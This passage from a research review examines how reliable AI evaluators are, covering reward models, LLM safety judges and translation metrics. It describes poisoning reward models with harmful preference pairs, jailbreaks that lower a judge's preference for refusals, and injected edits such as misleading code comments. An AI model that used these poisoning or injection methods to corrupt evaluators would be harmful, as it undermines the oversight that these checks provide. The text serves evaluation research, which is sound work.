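| Llama-3.1-8B, tested on weak answers | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral-8B, tested on weak answers | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-24B, tested on weak answers | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

They conclude that updating gives a more balanced judge, and that for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B it nearly removes the advantage of retraining from scratch. The listed accuracies show a weaker effect. Updating raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on strong answers by 3.3 points but barely changed the other two, and all three remained about 4 points behind the judges retrained from scratch. Those judges were trained on the strong answers for three passes instead of one, which could account for some of the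 difference.

The result also depended on β, which in DPO controls how close a model stays to its starting point. The table uses the higher of the two values the team tried. With the lower one, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B became less accurate on both weak and strong answers than before the update.

### When the best answer depends on who is asking

In these mathematics tests, the right answer is the same for every user. Many other requests have several good answers, and the best one depends on what the user wants. For example, a lawyer and a teenager who ask what armed robbery is need different explanations.

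Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark from such cases. They took requests about everyday matters, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each. The answers differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. Language models then rewrote each request four times, so that a different answer was best for each version.

In one version of the armed robbery question, the person asking is drafting legal documents and needs a precise definition, so the best answer is short and formal. In another, the person is preparing a safety workshop for teenagers, so the best answer is long and conversational. Each version also has two paraphrases, which should not change the ranking of the answers. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets of four answers.

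With this design, a reward model cannot beat random guessing just by preferring long or polished answers, a common shortcut. A model that ignores the request ranks the four answers the same way every time, so it puts the right answer first for exactly one of the four versions and scores 25%.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting a model once for each way of obtaining its scores. The best picked the right answer 49.27% of the time. In comparisons between the right answer and one of the others, where chance is 50%, the highest accuracy was 69.97%.

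| Evaluator | Right answer out of four (%) | Right answer out of two (%) | Same ranking for all three phrasings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| Any fixed ranking that ignores the request | 25.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 49.3 | 69.8 | 16.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 | 34.6 | 58.1 | 40.0 |
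| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 | 20.0 | 43.8 | 49.4 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a specialised reward model, matched a general model about 30 times its size and was far more consistent across paraphrases. Consistency is of little use without accuracy, and the two implicit reward models picked the right answer only 30–31% of the time, although they kept the same ranking 56–59% of the time, about as often as the Skywork model. They were probably stable partly because their scores depended little on the request. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family, which includes one of the implicit models, picked the right answer 39.3% of the time. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit models generalise better.

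The benchmark counts a tie as an error, and scores on a coarse scale often tie, so Qwen2.5-7B's below-chance score does not mean that it preferred the wrong style.

The low scores may have causes other than inattention. Language models wrote the requests and answers and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the sets. Some sets may have no clear best answer. The best specialised model was least accurate on reasoning, at 42.0%, compared with 56.1% on everyday requests. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical solutions and code leave less room for differences in style.

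Even a perfect evaluator has to guess when the request does not reveal what the user wants. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on subjective preferences without giving them the user's criteria. Their scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the subjective one. Human annotators agree with one another only about 70–80% of the time on such preferences, so even a better model had little room to improve on these scores. RMGAP's requests do contain the relevant information, so failures on it are more clearly the evaluator's fault.

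*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests evaluators on the preferences of individual users. In each pair of answers, one follows a particular user's preferences and the other is designed to neglect them. The researchers aim to keep the general quality of the two answers equal.

One remedy is to include the criteria in the evaluator's input. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces a reward model that reads a principle written in ordinary language along with the request and the answers, so a user can change the criteria without collecting new preferences. The paper reports that conventional reward models, even those that do well on fixed preferences, often struggle to follow such a principle.

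### Harmful preferences that spread

Developers usually want what an evaluator learns to carry over to new material, but Puri and Prakash (2026) showed in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that harmful preferences can carry over too. They took two strong reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions. Both answers in a pair sounded competent, but one gave harmful advice and was labelled as better. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure, and the harmful answer says emergency care is usually unnecessary.

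They then tested the reward models on eight areas of advice, including law, sport and computer security. The test pairs were written by a different language model from the training pairs, so the reward models could not succeed by recognising the training pairs' style. A second test used eight open-ended questions from earlier research on language models, such as what the model would wish for.

| Harmful answer preferred (%) | Eight areas of advice | Open-ended questions |
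|---|---|---|
| Llama model, before training | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama model, medical training | 87.6 | 16.9 |
| Llama model, financial training | 97.6 | 36.9 |
| Qwen model, before training | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen model, medical training | 91.5 | 23.7 |
| Qwen model, financial training | 95.7 | 51.0 |

The preference spread almost completely to other kinds of advice and partly to general questions. As before, it spread more to similar questions. After financial training, the Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs about a husband and 68% of pairs about making a quick buck, both close to ordinary requests for advice, but in only 3% of pairs about historical figures.

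To check that the harmful content had caused the preference for harm, Puri and Prakash trained the models on pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite one marked as better. Models trained this way preferred harmful advice in 7–10% of the advice pairs and almost never on the open-ended questions. The more polite answers tended to be vaguer and more reassuring, as harmful answers often are, which may explain the remaining preference for harm.

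Puri and Prakash also examined how the models represent answers internally. A reward model of this kind represents an answer as a vector and scores it by how closely that vector lines up with a fixed direction. An angle below 90° gives a positive score and an angle above 90° a negative one. In the original Llama model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones, a gap of 14.9°. Politeness training shrank the gap to 1.2°, with sound answers still closer to the fixed direction. Harmful training slightly reversed the gap, leaving harmful answers closer by 1.1° to 1.4°.

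The gap between the reward model's scores for good and bad answers shrank before it reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had closed by 70%, but the model still scored good answers higher. Any narrow training may therefore leave a reward model with only small differences between its scores for good and bad answers, which a little harmful data can then reverse. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the reversal requires this shrinking.

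The altered models lost only 3.1 to 5.3 points overall on RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark, and both altered Llama models still outscored the original Qwen model. A developer who downloads a reward model and checks only its overall score could therefore easily miss the change. The altered models' scores on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 6.6 to 12.2 points but stayed above 80%, so they had not come to prefer every kind of harm. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with the altered models, so they have not shown that training on these scores would harm a model, though the risk is plausible.

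## Human checks of judges that grade safety

Safety testing also gives judges answers unlike those they were validated on. Researchers send a model harmful requests, often reworked to get past its refusals, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The published attack success rate is the share of requests that produce at least one answer labelled harmful. A judge that flags harmless answers inflates this rate, while one that misses harmful answers makes the model look safer than it is.

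Developers usually validate these judges against human ratings of a fixed set of answers, and they report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) argues that such tests leave out three kinds of shift. The method used to obtain an answer can distort its text, models differ in how they write, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise.

### The Coin Flip audit

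The team took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and put them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They obtained answers by asking directly and by using four automated methods. People then rated answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

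The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and had the annotation company Labelbox rate another 4,272. Labelbox's raters first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the raters' assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether an answer was harmful.

Most answers were refusals, and rating them all would have used up the budget. People therefore rated only answers that a first judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They found 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags in the sample were false alarms. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but it also reports that higher ratings were rarer, which fits these counts.)

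Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. For the main comparison they used 2,746 answers, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each combination of model and method, so guessing would score 50%.

The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher than that. The paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy depended on which model had answered and how the team had obtained the answer. When the team simply asked the question, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. Each combination had about 137 answers on average, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, so the 45% is compatible with guessing. Smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge overall. Accuracy also varied by category of harm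 and considerably between individual requests.

For Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the method, while chance would give 50%. This measure uses no cut-off score, so a badly chosen cut-off does not explain the errors.

The team audited answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, and this selection strongly affects the result. If a judge recognises all 900 plain refusals among 1,000 answers and gets half of the other 100 right, it is 95% accurate overall but no better than chance on the answers that determine the success rate. Judges that share StrongREJECT's weaknesses will also tend to repeat its mistakes on answers it flagged. The audit therefore shows that a second judge adds little once StrongREJECT has flagged an answer, which is a narrower result than the title suggests.

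### Correcting the success rates

To remove false alarms from a reported success rate, the team multiplied it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also found harmful:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 25% gives a corrected rate of 20%. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. It makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gives a judge many chances to produce a false positive.

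The correction is rough because it treats a request with several flagged answers the same as a request with one, even though the first is more likely to include a real success. The correction can also only lower the rate, because nobody rated the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, and some of those may have been harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting it as a success. If 20% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is 20% with one flagged answer, 67% with five and 89% with ten. The errors are probably not independent, since some requests were much harder to judge than others, so the real gain would be smaller.

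Another proposal is ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The judges' average accuracy rises to 70% on this set, but some of the gain may be luck because the team chose the requests using the same judges and human labels. Restricting a benchmark to these requests also leaves out harms that are difficult to recognise. A companion set for testing new judges, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly.

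Letting the judges vote did not solve the problem. On several requests they were almost unanimous and still wrong.

### Better results on other samples

Some of the same judges do well on other human-labelled data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on 400 answers that included refusals. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%, although the study used a prompted version of StrongREJECT, not the fine-tuned one that filtered the Coin Flip sample. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, had the highest agreement at 92.3%. Its developers also built this dataset, so JADES and the dataset may share a definition of harm.

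Mu also tested judges on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. Human labellers counted 73 as successful attacks, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate. StrongREJECT reached 93.0% accuracy, which is the best evidence that judges can do more than recognise refusals. But accuracy was again a poor guide to precision. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, yet about 35% of the answers it flagged were not successful attacks.

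In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from ordinary data and had a language model change only their style, for example by rewriting them as stories. People who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels every time.

| Judge | Accuracy on original answers (%) | Harmful answers missed, original (%) | Harmful answers missed, as stories (%) |
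|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92 | 4 | 2 |
| HarmBench classifier | 83 | 12 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 70 | 50 | 70 |

The 24-point rise for HarmBench's classifier comes from 12 of the 50 harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in the stories, though it flagged slightly more harmless ones. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A good result on ordinary answers therefore does not show how a judge will handle the same content in another form.

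### Judges that miss harmful answers

Judges can miss compliance as well as raise false alarms. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight general-purpose models sort 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labelled no answers as compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 that way. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers, because most were refusals.

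A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Given how often each model used each label, the two models would have agreed on about 60% of the answers by chance, and κ was only 0.45. Simply printing the number of answers in each class would have revealed the problem.

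The reference judge, Gemini, was also too lenient, which could not be seen from the counts. People who rated a sample of the answers put compliance at 28.2%, while Gemini put it at 14.9% on the same items. After weighting, the sample had an effective size of only about 33 answers, so the human figure could be off by 15 points in either direction.

Evaluators differ in which kind of error they usually make. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found that their judges tended to flag safe answers. They also left one of their 12 attack types out of the results because of a limitation in the evaluator. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their evaluator against 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of harmful answers but flagged only 2.3% of harmless ones.

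### When the policy changes

What counts as harmful depends on the setting. A newspaper may need accurate descriptions of violence that a children's service would forbid, so developers write their own policy into the judge's prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges follow such a policy. Most of their tests concerned users' requests, but they found a similar pattern with answers.

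Removing the standard policy from the prompt barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the judges were already applying something similar. The team then tried two unusual policies. One allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. The other banned even neutral mentions of sensitive subjects, such as a request for resources on self-harm. Following the new policies would have changed over 15% of verdicts on prompts in four languages, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

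The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule in principle. Most made no mistakes under an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, although the Claude models and Tiny Aya got 15–45% of cases wrong when the text was harmful by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport. In another test, Alloula and colleagues kept the unusual policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and removed all mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts. They were able to follow the policies, but their existing concept of safety apparently interfered.

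Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges more responsive. Their judges read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether the agents had broken a policy. The team reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed for each version. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Verdicts can change even when the prompt stays the same, so they subtracted the rate of change in unchanged reruns from the effect of rewording.

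| Judge | Verdicts changed by a plain rerun (%) | Further changes from rewording (points) | Verdicts changed by a lenient policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Under the lenient policy, all but one of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The table shows much larger effects from real changes than from rewording, although Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to both with comparable strength. Rewording still matters, especially in close comparisons. Moving a policy's exceptions into a separate section at the start changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the rate seen when rerunning the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, showed no such effect overall.

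The two studies are compatible. A lenient policy requires a judge to tolerate somewhat more risk, while Alloula and colleagues' policies contradicted common ideas of what is harmful. Also, the direction of the changes does not show that each judge changed the right number of verdicts.

### Human raters disagree too

Some apparent errors by judges are disputes about what counts as harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 answers. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. The judge marked 163, and its verdicts matched the first person's more closely than the second person's did.

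In *BabelSafe* (2026), combining several raters' judgments brought them closer to the benchmark's labels. Ten people checked each answer against a written rule. Individual raters matched the label 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched it 82.7% of the time. A language model had produced the labels, so the remaining disagreement could come from errors by the raters or by the model.

A longer policy does not guarantee agreement. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and language models the same detailed definitions, one over 300 lines long. On non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. Some annotators had assigned a conversation to a related category instead of checking the one in question. On harassment,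 the figures were close, at 43 for people and 38 for models. The models were more consistent, but the Coin Flip audit shows that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong.

Automatic judges also make errors on answers that human raters consider clear. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters examined 240 answers, deliberately including many on which automatic judges had disagreed, and resolved their own disagreements. They classed 108 answers as ambiguous. Of the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o judged 103 correctly and Llama Guard 102, so each was wrong on more than a fifth.

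### What human labels can settle

Automatic tests can show that judges are inconsistent, but not which verdict is correct. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 answers harmful. Most of the variation concerned copyright. Without human labels, Zhang could not tell which version was most accurate.

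Adding more judges does not fill this gap. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) labelled answers by majority vote of seven safety judges, whose agreement was low, with a multi-rater kappa of only about 0.23. The researchers discarded the disputed answers, which makes the remaining labels more dependable but removes the cases where a human opinion would be most useful.

Human audits are expensive and cover few cases. The 6,642 ratings in the Coin Flip audit covered 100 requests, five methods and four models, none of them proprietary. A smaller audit can estimate both kinds of error if people also rate a random sample of the answers that the judge passed as safe. However, this sample must be large when harmful answers are rare. If 2% of the passed answers are harmful, people have to read about 2,500 to find 50.

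## Tests with controlled edits

Controlled edits let researchers test an evaluator with far fewer human labels than an audit needs. Researchers change a text in a known way, so they know beforehand how the score should respond. For example, the score should fall if they replace a correct date with a wrong one, but stay the same if they add a blank line between two paragraphs.

A sensitivity test makes a text worse and checks that the evaluator's score falls, while an invariance test edits the text without changing its quality and checks that the score stays the same. An evaluator has to pass both. A judge that gives every text 7 out of 10 passes every invariance test, but it is useless because its score never reflects quality. A metric that deducts a point for any departure from an approved text passes every sensitivity test but also penalises good paraphrases.

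### Damaging one aspect at a time

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) built a broad early set of these tests in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They examined 25 metrics on six tasks: translation, summarisation, dialogue, question generation, image captioning and data-to-text generation. Human raters judge such texts on many aspects, 18 in this study, but most metrics return a single number. Of the 271 correlations the team calculated between a metric's scores and human ratings of one aspect, 228 were below 0.3 and only two were above 0.5.

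A low correlation does not show which faults a metric overlooks, so the team wrote 34 templates for automatically editing human-written texts. Most of the templates damage a text in one particular respect, while a few make changes that should not affect its score.

| Aspect | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of a translation | Negate the sentence | It will rain on Monday. | It will not rain on Monday. |
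| Answerability of a question | Drop the question word | When was he born? | Was he born? |
| Correctness of a caption | Change the gender | Two girls are playing | Two boys are playing |
| Relevance of text written from data | Change the name | Phillips was a child prodigy. | James was a child prodigy. |
| None (invariance test) | Write numbers as words | delayed by 2 hours | delayed by two hours |

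To find out how much each edit ought to matter, 15 computer science graduates gave every template a penalty from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change). The team then compared people's reaction with the metric's, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1:

gap = change in human score − change in metric score

Suppose the annotators give negation an average penalty of 8, so the human score falls by 0.8. If a metric's score falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, the gap is −0.8 − (−0.05) = −0.75. A gap of zero means the metric's score fell as much as the human score, and a negative gap means it fell too little.

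BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, which all use pretrained language models, were among the best metrics by correlation. Yet in translation, none of their scores changed nearly enough in response to negations, antonyms, or changed names and numbers. In dialogue, no metric's score changed properly when a generic reply such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" replaced the original. Most metrics for generated questions did not penalise a missing question word.

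BLEURT and MoverScore detected jumbled word order, while BERTScore did not. BERTScore handled numbers written as words better than BLEURT, and it rightly still gave a high score to a different but equally correct text. Sai and colleagues suggest combining metrics that complement each other.

The size of the gap can be misleading. Annotators rated each template once, not each edited text, so a negation in a minor clause counts as much as one that reverses the whole message. The gap also depends on how widely a metric's scores are spread. A metric whose scores all lie close together can rank every damaged text below the original and still show a large gap.

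Doddapaneni and colleagues applied the same idea to language-model judges in 2024, with a benchmark called FBI. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's edits damaged factual accuracy, instruction following, the coherence of long answers, or reasoning, and the judges often failed to detect the drop in quality.

### Empty and wrong-language translations

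A metric should also give low scores to output that is not a translation at all. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* tested this by replacing a real system's translations with empty lines, with unrelated human-written sentences, and with the same sentences in shuffled word order. The COMET-22 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text scored | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
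|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |
| Empty line | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |

On average, COMET clearly separated real translations from worthless ones. An empty line preserves none of the meaning, so it should score zero whatever the source sentence is, but COMET's scores for empty lines varied with the source. In a few cases, an empty line scored higher than the real translation. The worst result came from the version without a reference, which scored the empty line higher for 8 of 550 German sentences.

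Text in the wrong language was a more serious problem. Real translations from English into Russian scored 0.853, and Ukrainian translations of the same sentences scored only slightly lower, at 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, still above the 0.463 for unrelated sentences in correct Russian. COMET was given a Russian reference each time. It seems to reward text with the right meaning in almost any language, and nothing in its design enforces the requested language.

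The cause is probably COMET's training data, which contains few or no empty lines rated zero because human raters score the output of working translation systems. The recommended remedies are simple checks outside the metric. Users can give empty lines a score of zero, do the same for any text that a language-identification program finds to be in the wrong language, and compare the result with a string-matching metric such as BLEU. Juraska and colleagues instead added artificial examples of such failures to the training data for MetricX-25.

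Users can also make COMET less reliable by compressing it to run faster. Storing its numbers at half the usual precision did no harm. Reducing them to 8-bit integers raised its average score for English-to-German translations from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of pairs of translation systems that it ranked correctly fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

### Four kinds of planted error

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* uses planted errors to compare judges. GPT-4o expanded correct answers to exam-style questions into short explanations, then wrote a flawed version of each with one of four errors: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim, or a missing qualification. Each of the 2,092 pairs also has a polished version and one in which padding roughly doubles the length of the flawed answer. Every judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

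In the tests of style and length, as in the test of order, a judge gets credit only if it picks the better answer in both versions of a pair.

Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most parts of the full test, so the researchers also examined 245 harder pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on these, at 89.7%, compared with 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku did better on missing qualifications, scoring 70.5% to Sonnet's 59.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 90.8% of exaggerated claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 72.4%.

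The seven judges' ranking at spotting invented facts was nearly the reverse of their ranking at spotting missing qualifications, with a correlation of −0.86. Because choosing pairs by the judges' own mistakes could distort such comparisons, the researchers made another 139 hard pairs without looking at any judge's errors. On these pairs too, the two judges that were best at noticing omissions were among the bottom three overall. A developer who picks a judge for medical advice by overall accuracy could easily choose the wrong one, since a missing warning can matter as much as a false statement in that setting.

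### reWordBench: edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive invariance tests of reward models. The best models score 95% or more on RewardBench, and the team suspected that part of this success came from overfitting to the benchmark. Each RewardBench item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. The team applied 28 transformations to these items and checked whether models still preferred the better answer.

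The test looked at the ranking of answers because few edits leave quality exactly the same. Quotation marks around an answer make it slightly uglier, so a lower score might be fair. But if both answers get the same quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

The transformations fall into three groups:

- Nine controlled edits use fixed templates. They add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random web address or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Others put the better answer next to the request with an instruction to ignore it, or encode the request in a simple letter-shifting cipher.
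- Ten naturalistic edits imitate noise from real use. They include paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, typing errors, a deleted word, and letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets.
- Nine targeted edits apply to particular subjects. Five change Python programs or the format of mathematical answers, and four add a "jailbreak" to a harmful request, a passage designed to talk a chatbot out of refusing.

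The team tested seven reward models that score each answer numerically and three judges that compare two answers directly, all among the best on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit for four of the ten, and guessing would score 50%.

| Edit (accuracy in %) | Skywork-Reward, 8B | URM, 8B | Skywork-Reward, 27B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 87 → 86 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
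| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Better answer shown first, to be ignored | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 79 → 64 | 95 → 81 |
| Mathematical answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Both programs marked "bad" | 93 → 93 | 86 → 89 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
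| Right program marked "bad", wrong one "good" | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| The other program added at the end | 93 → 15 | 86 → 13 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |

Some edits had almost no effect, while paraphrasing lowered these models' performance by 10 to 16 points. Larger models and models that compare answers directly were not reliably more robust. Typing errors lowered performance more for the 27-billion-parameter reward model than for either of the 8-billion-parameter ones.

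The largest drops in score came from adding comments to program code, which have no effect when the program runs. When the team wrote "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one, all four models in the table scored below chance. The scores of three of them hardly changed when both programs carried the comment "bad", so what misled those three was the meaning of the comments rather than the extra text. A person reading quickly might also hesitate over a program labelled "bad", so this edit is less neutral than a paraphrase.

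For the last edit in the table, the team added the wrong program after the correct one, or the correct program after the wrong one. Only the first program in each answer would run, because it ends with a return statement. The two smaller models scored 15% and 13%, as if they were judging each answer by its second program.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution put the final answer in a box and every wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer", so a model could score well by favouring boxed answers. Swapping the formats reduced Skywork-Reward's accuracy from 95% to 73%. That was still well above chance, so the model had learned something about mathematics as well as this shortcut.

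The jailbreaks affected a few models drastically. When a request was harmful, the Self-taught evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge, correctly preferred the refusal 91% of the time. Two of the four jailbreaks reduced that rate to 8% and 12%. Skywork-Critic, which is the same size, never fell below 89%.

A model's accuracy can also rise after a meaningless edit. Another reward model, QRM, went from 71% to 83% when the team added empty phrases to both the request and the answers. This gain is no more reassuring than a loss, because the phrases contain nothing that could help. Among the seven reward models that give scores, the one that was most accurate before an edit was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 edits. The model with the best RewardBench score can therefore do worse than others on slightly different text.

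### Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model steadier. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer in HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with human ratings, and trained a model to minimise:

(score of answer − human rating)² + α × (score of answer − score of paraphrase)²

The constant α, set to 10, is the weight of the consistency term. Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, and the model gives it 3.5 and its paraphrase 3.1. The squared error against the rating adds 0.25 to the loss, and the squared difference between the two scores adds 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. Bringing the two scores together therefore reduces the loss more than matching the rating does. The rating term keeps the model from giving every answer the same score, which would reduce the consistency term to zero.

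| Accuracy (%) | Standard, original text | Standard, after edits | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy after edits in all four categories. On Chat Hard, the loss fell from 16.6 points to 8.7, which the team describes as cutting the damage roughly in half. But more than half of that improvement came from the new model being 4.2 points less accurate on the original text. It was only 3.6 points more accurate on the edited text. On Safety, it was less accurate on both. The team suggests that this is because HelpSteer2 contains no examples about safety. But HelpSteer2 contains no explicit mathematics or programming either, and accuracy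 on edited reasoning problems still rose, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

The benefit carried over to edits the model had not trained on. With paraphrases excluded, the average loss fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Oddly, the loss from paraphrasing itself barely changed on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5), so the model did not improve in those two categories by learning that paraphrases are equivalent. The consistency term may have made it less responsive to surface details in general.

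The team also added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, with the same ratings as the originals. This helped less than the consistency term. On Chat, for example, accuracy after edits reached 80.8%, compared with 82.6% for the consistency term.

To test whether a steadier reward model is also more useful, they generated 64 answers to each request and had each reward model choose the best. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of answers of nearly equal length, it preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the setting, with 100 to 250 pairs in each. The 52% result could easily be due to chance. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases used in training, so a human check would be useful.

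### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge model's instructions can also be reworded without changing the question. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items with human labels. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The text being judged stayed the same.

Like Weng and colleagues, the team allowed for verdicts that change even when the prompt does not. They ran each prompt twice and calculated:

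effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical runs

If a judge gives the same verdict 95% of the time when the test is repeated unchanged and 80% of the time after rewording, the effect is −15 points. The table shows averages over the judges that were consistent enough to measure.

| Task | Possible answers | Effect of rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
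| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Preferred answer | A or B | −4.5 |
| More relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 |

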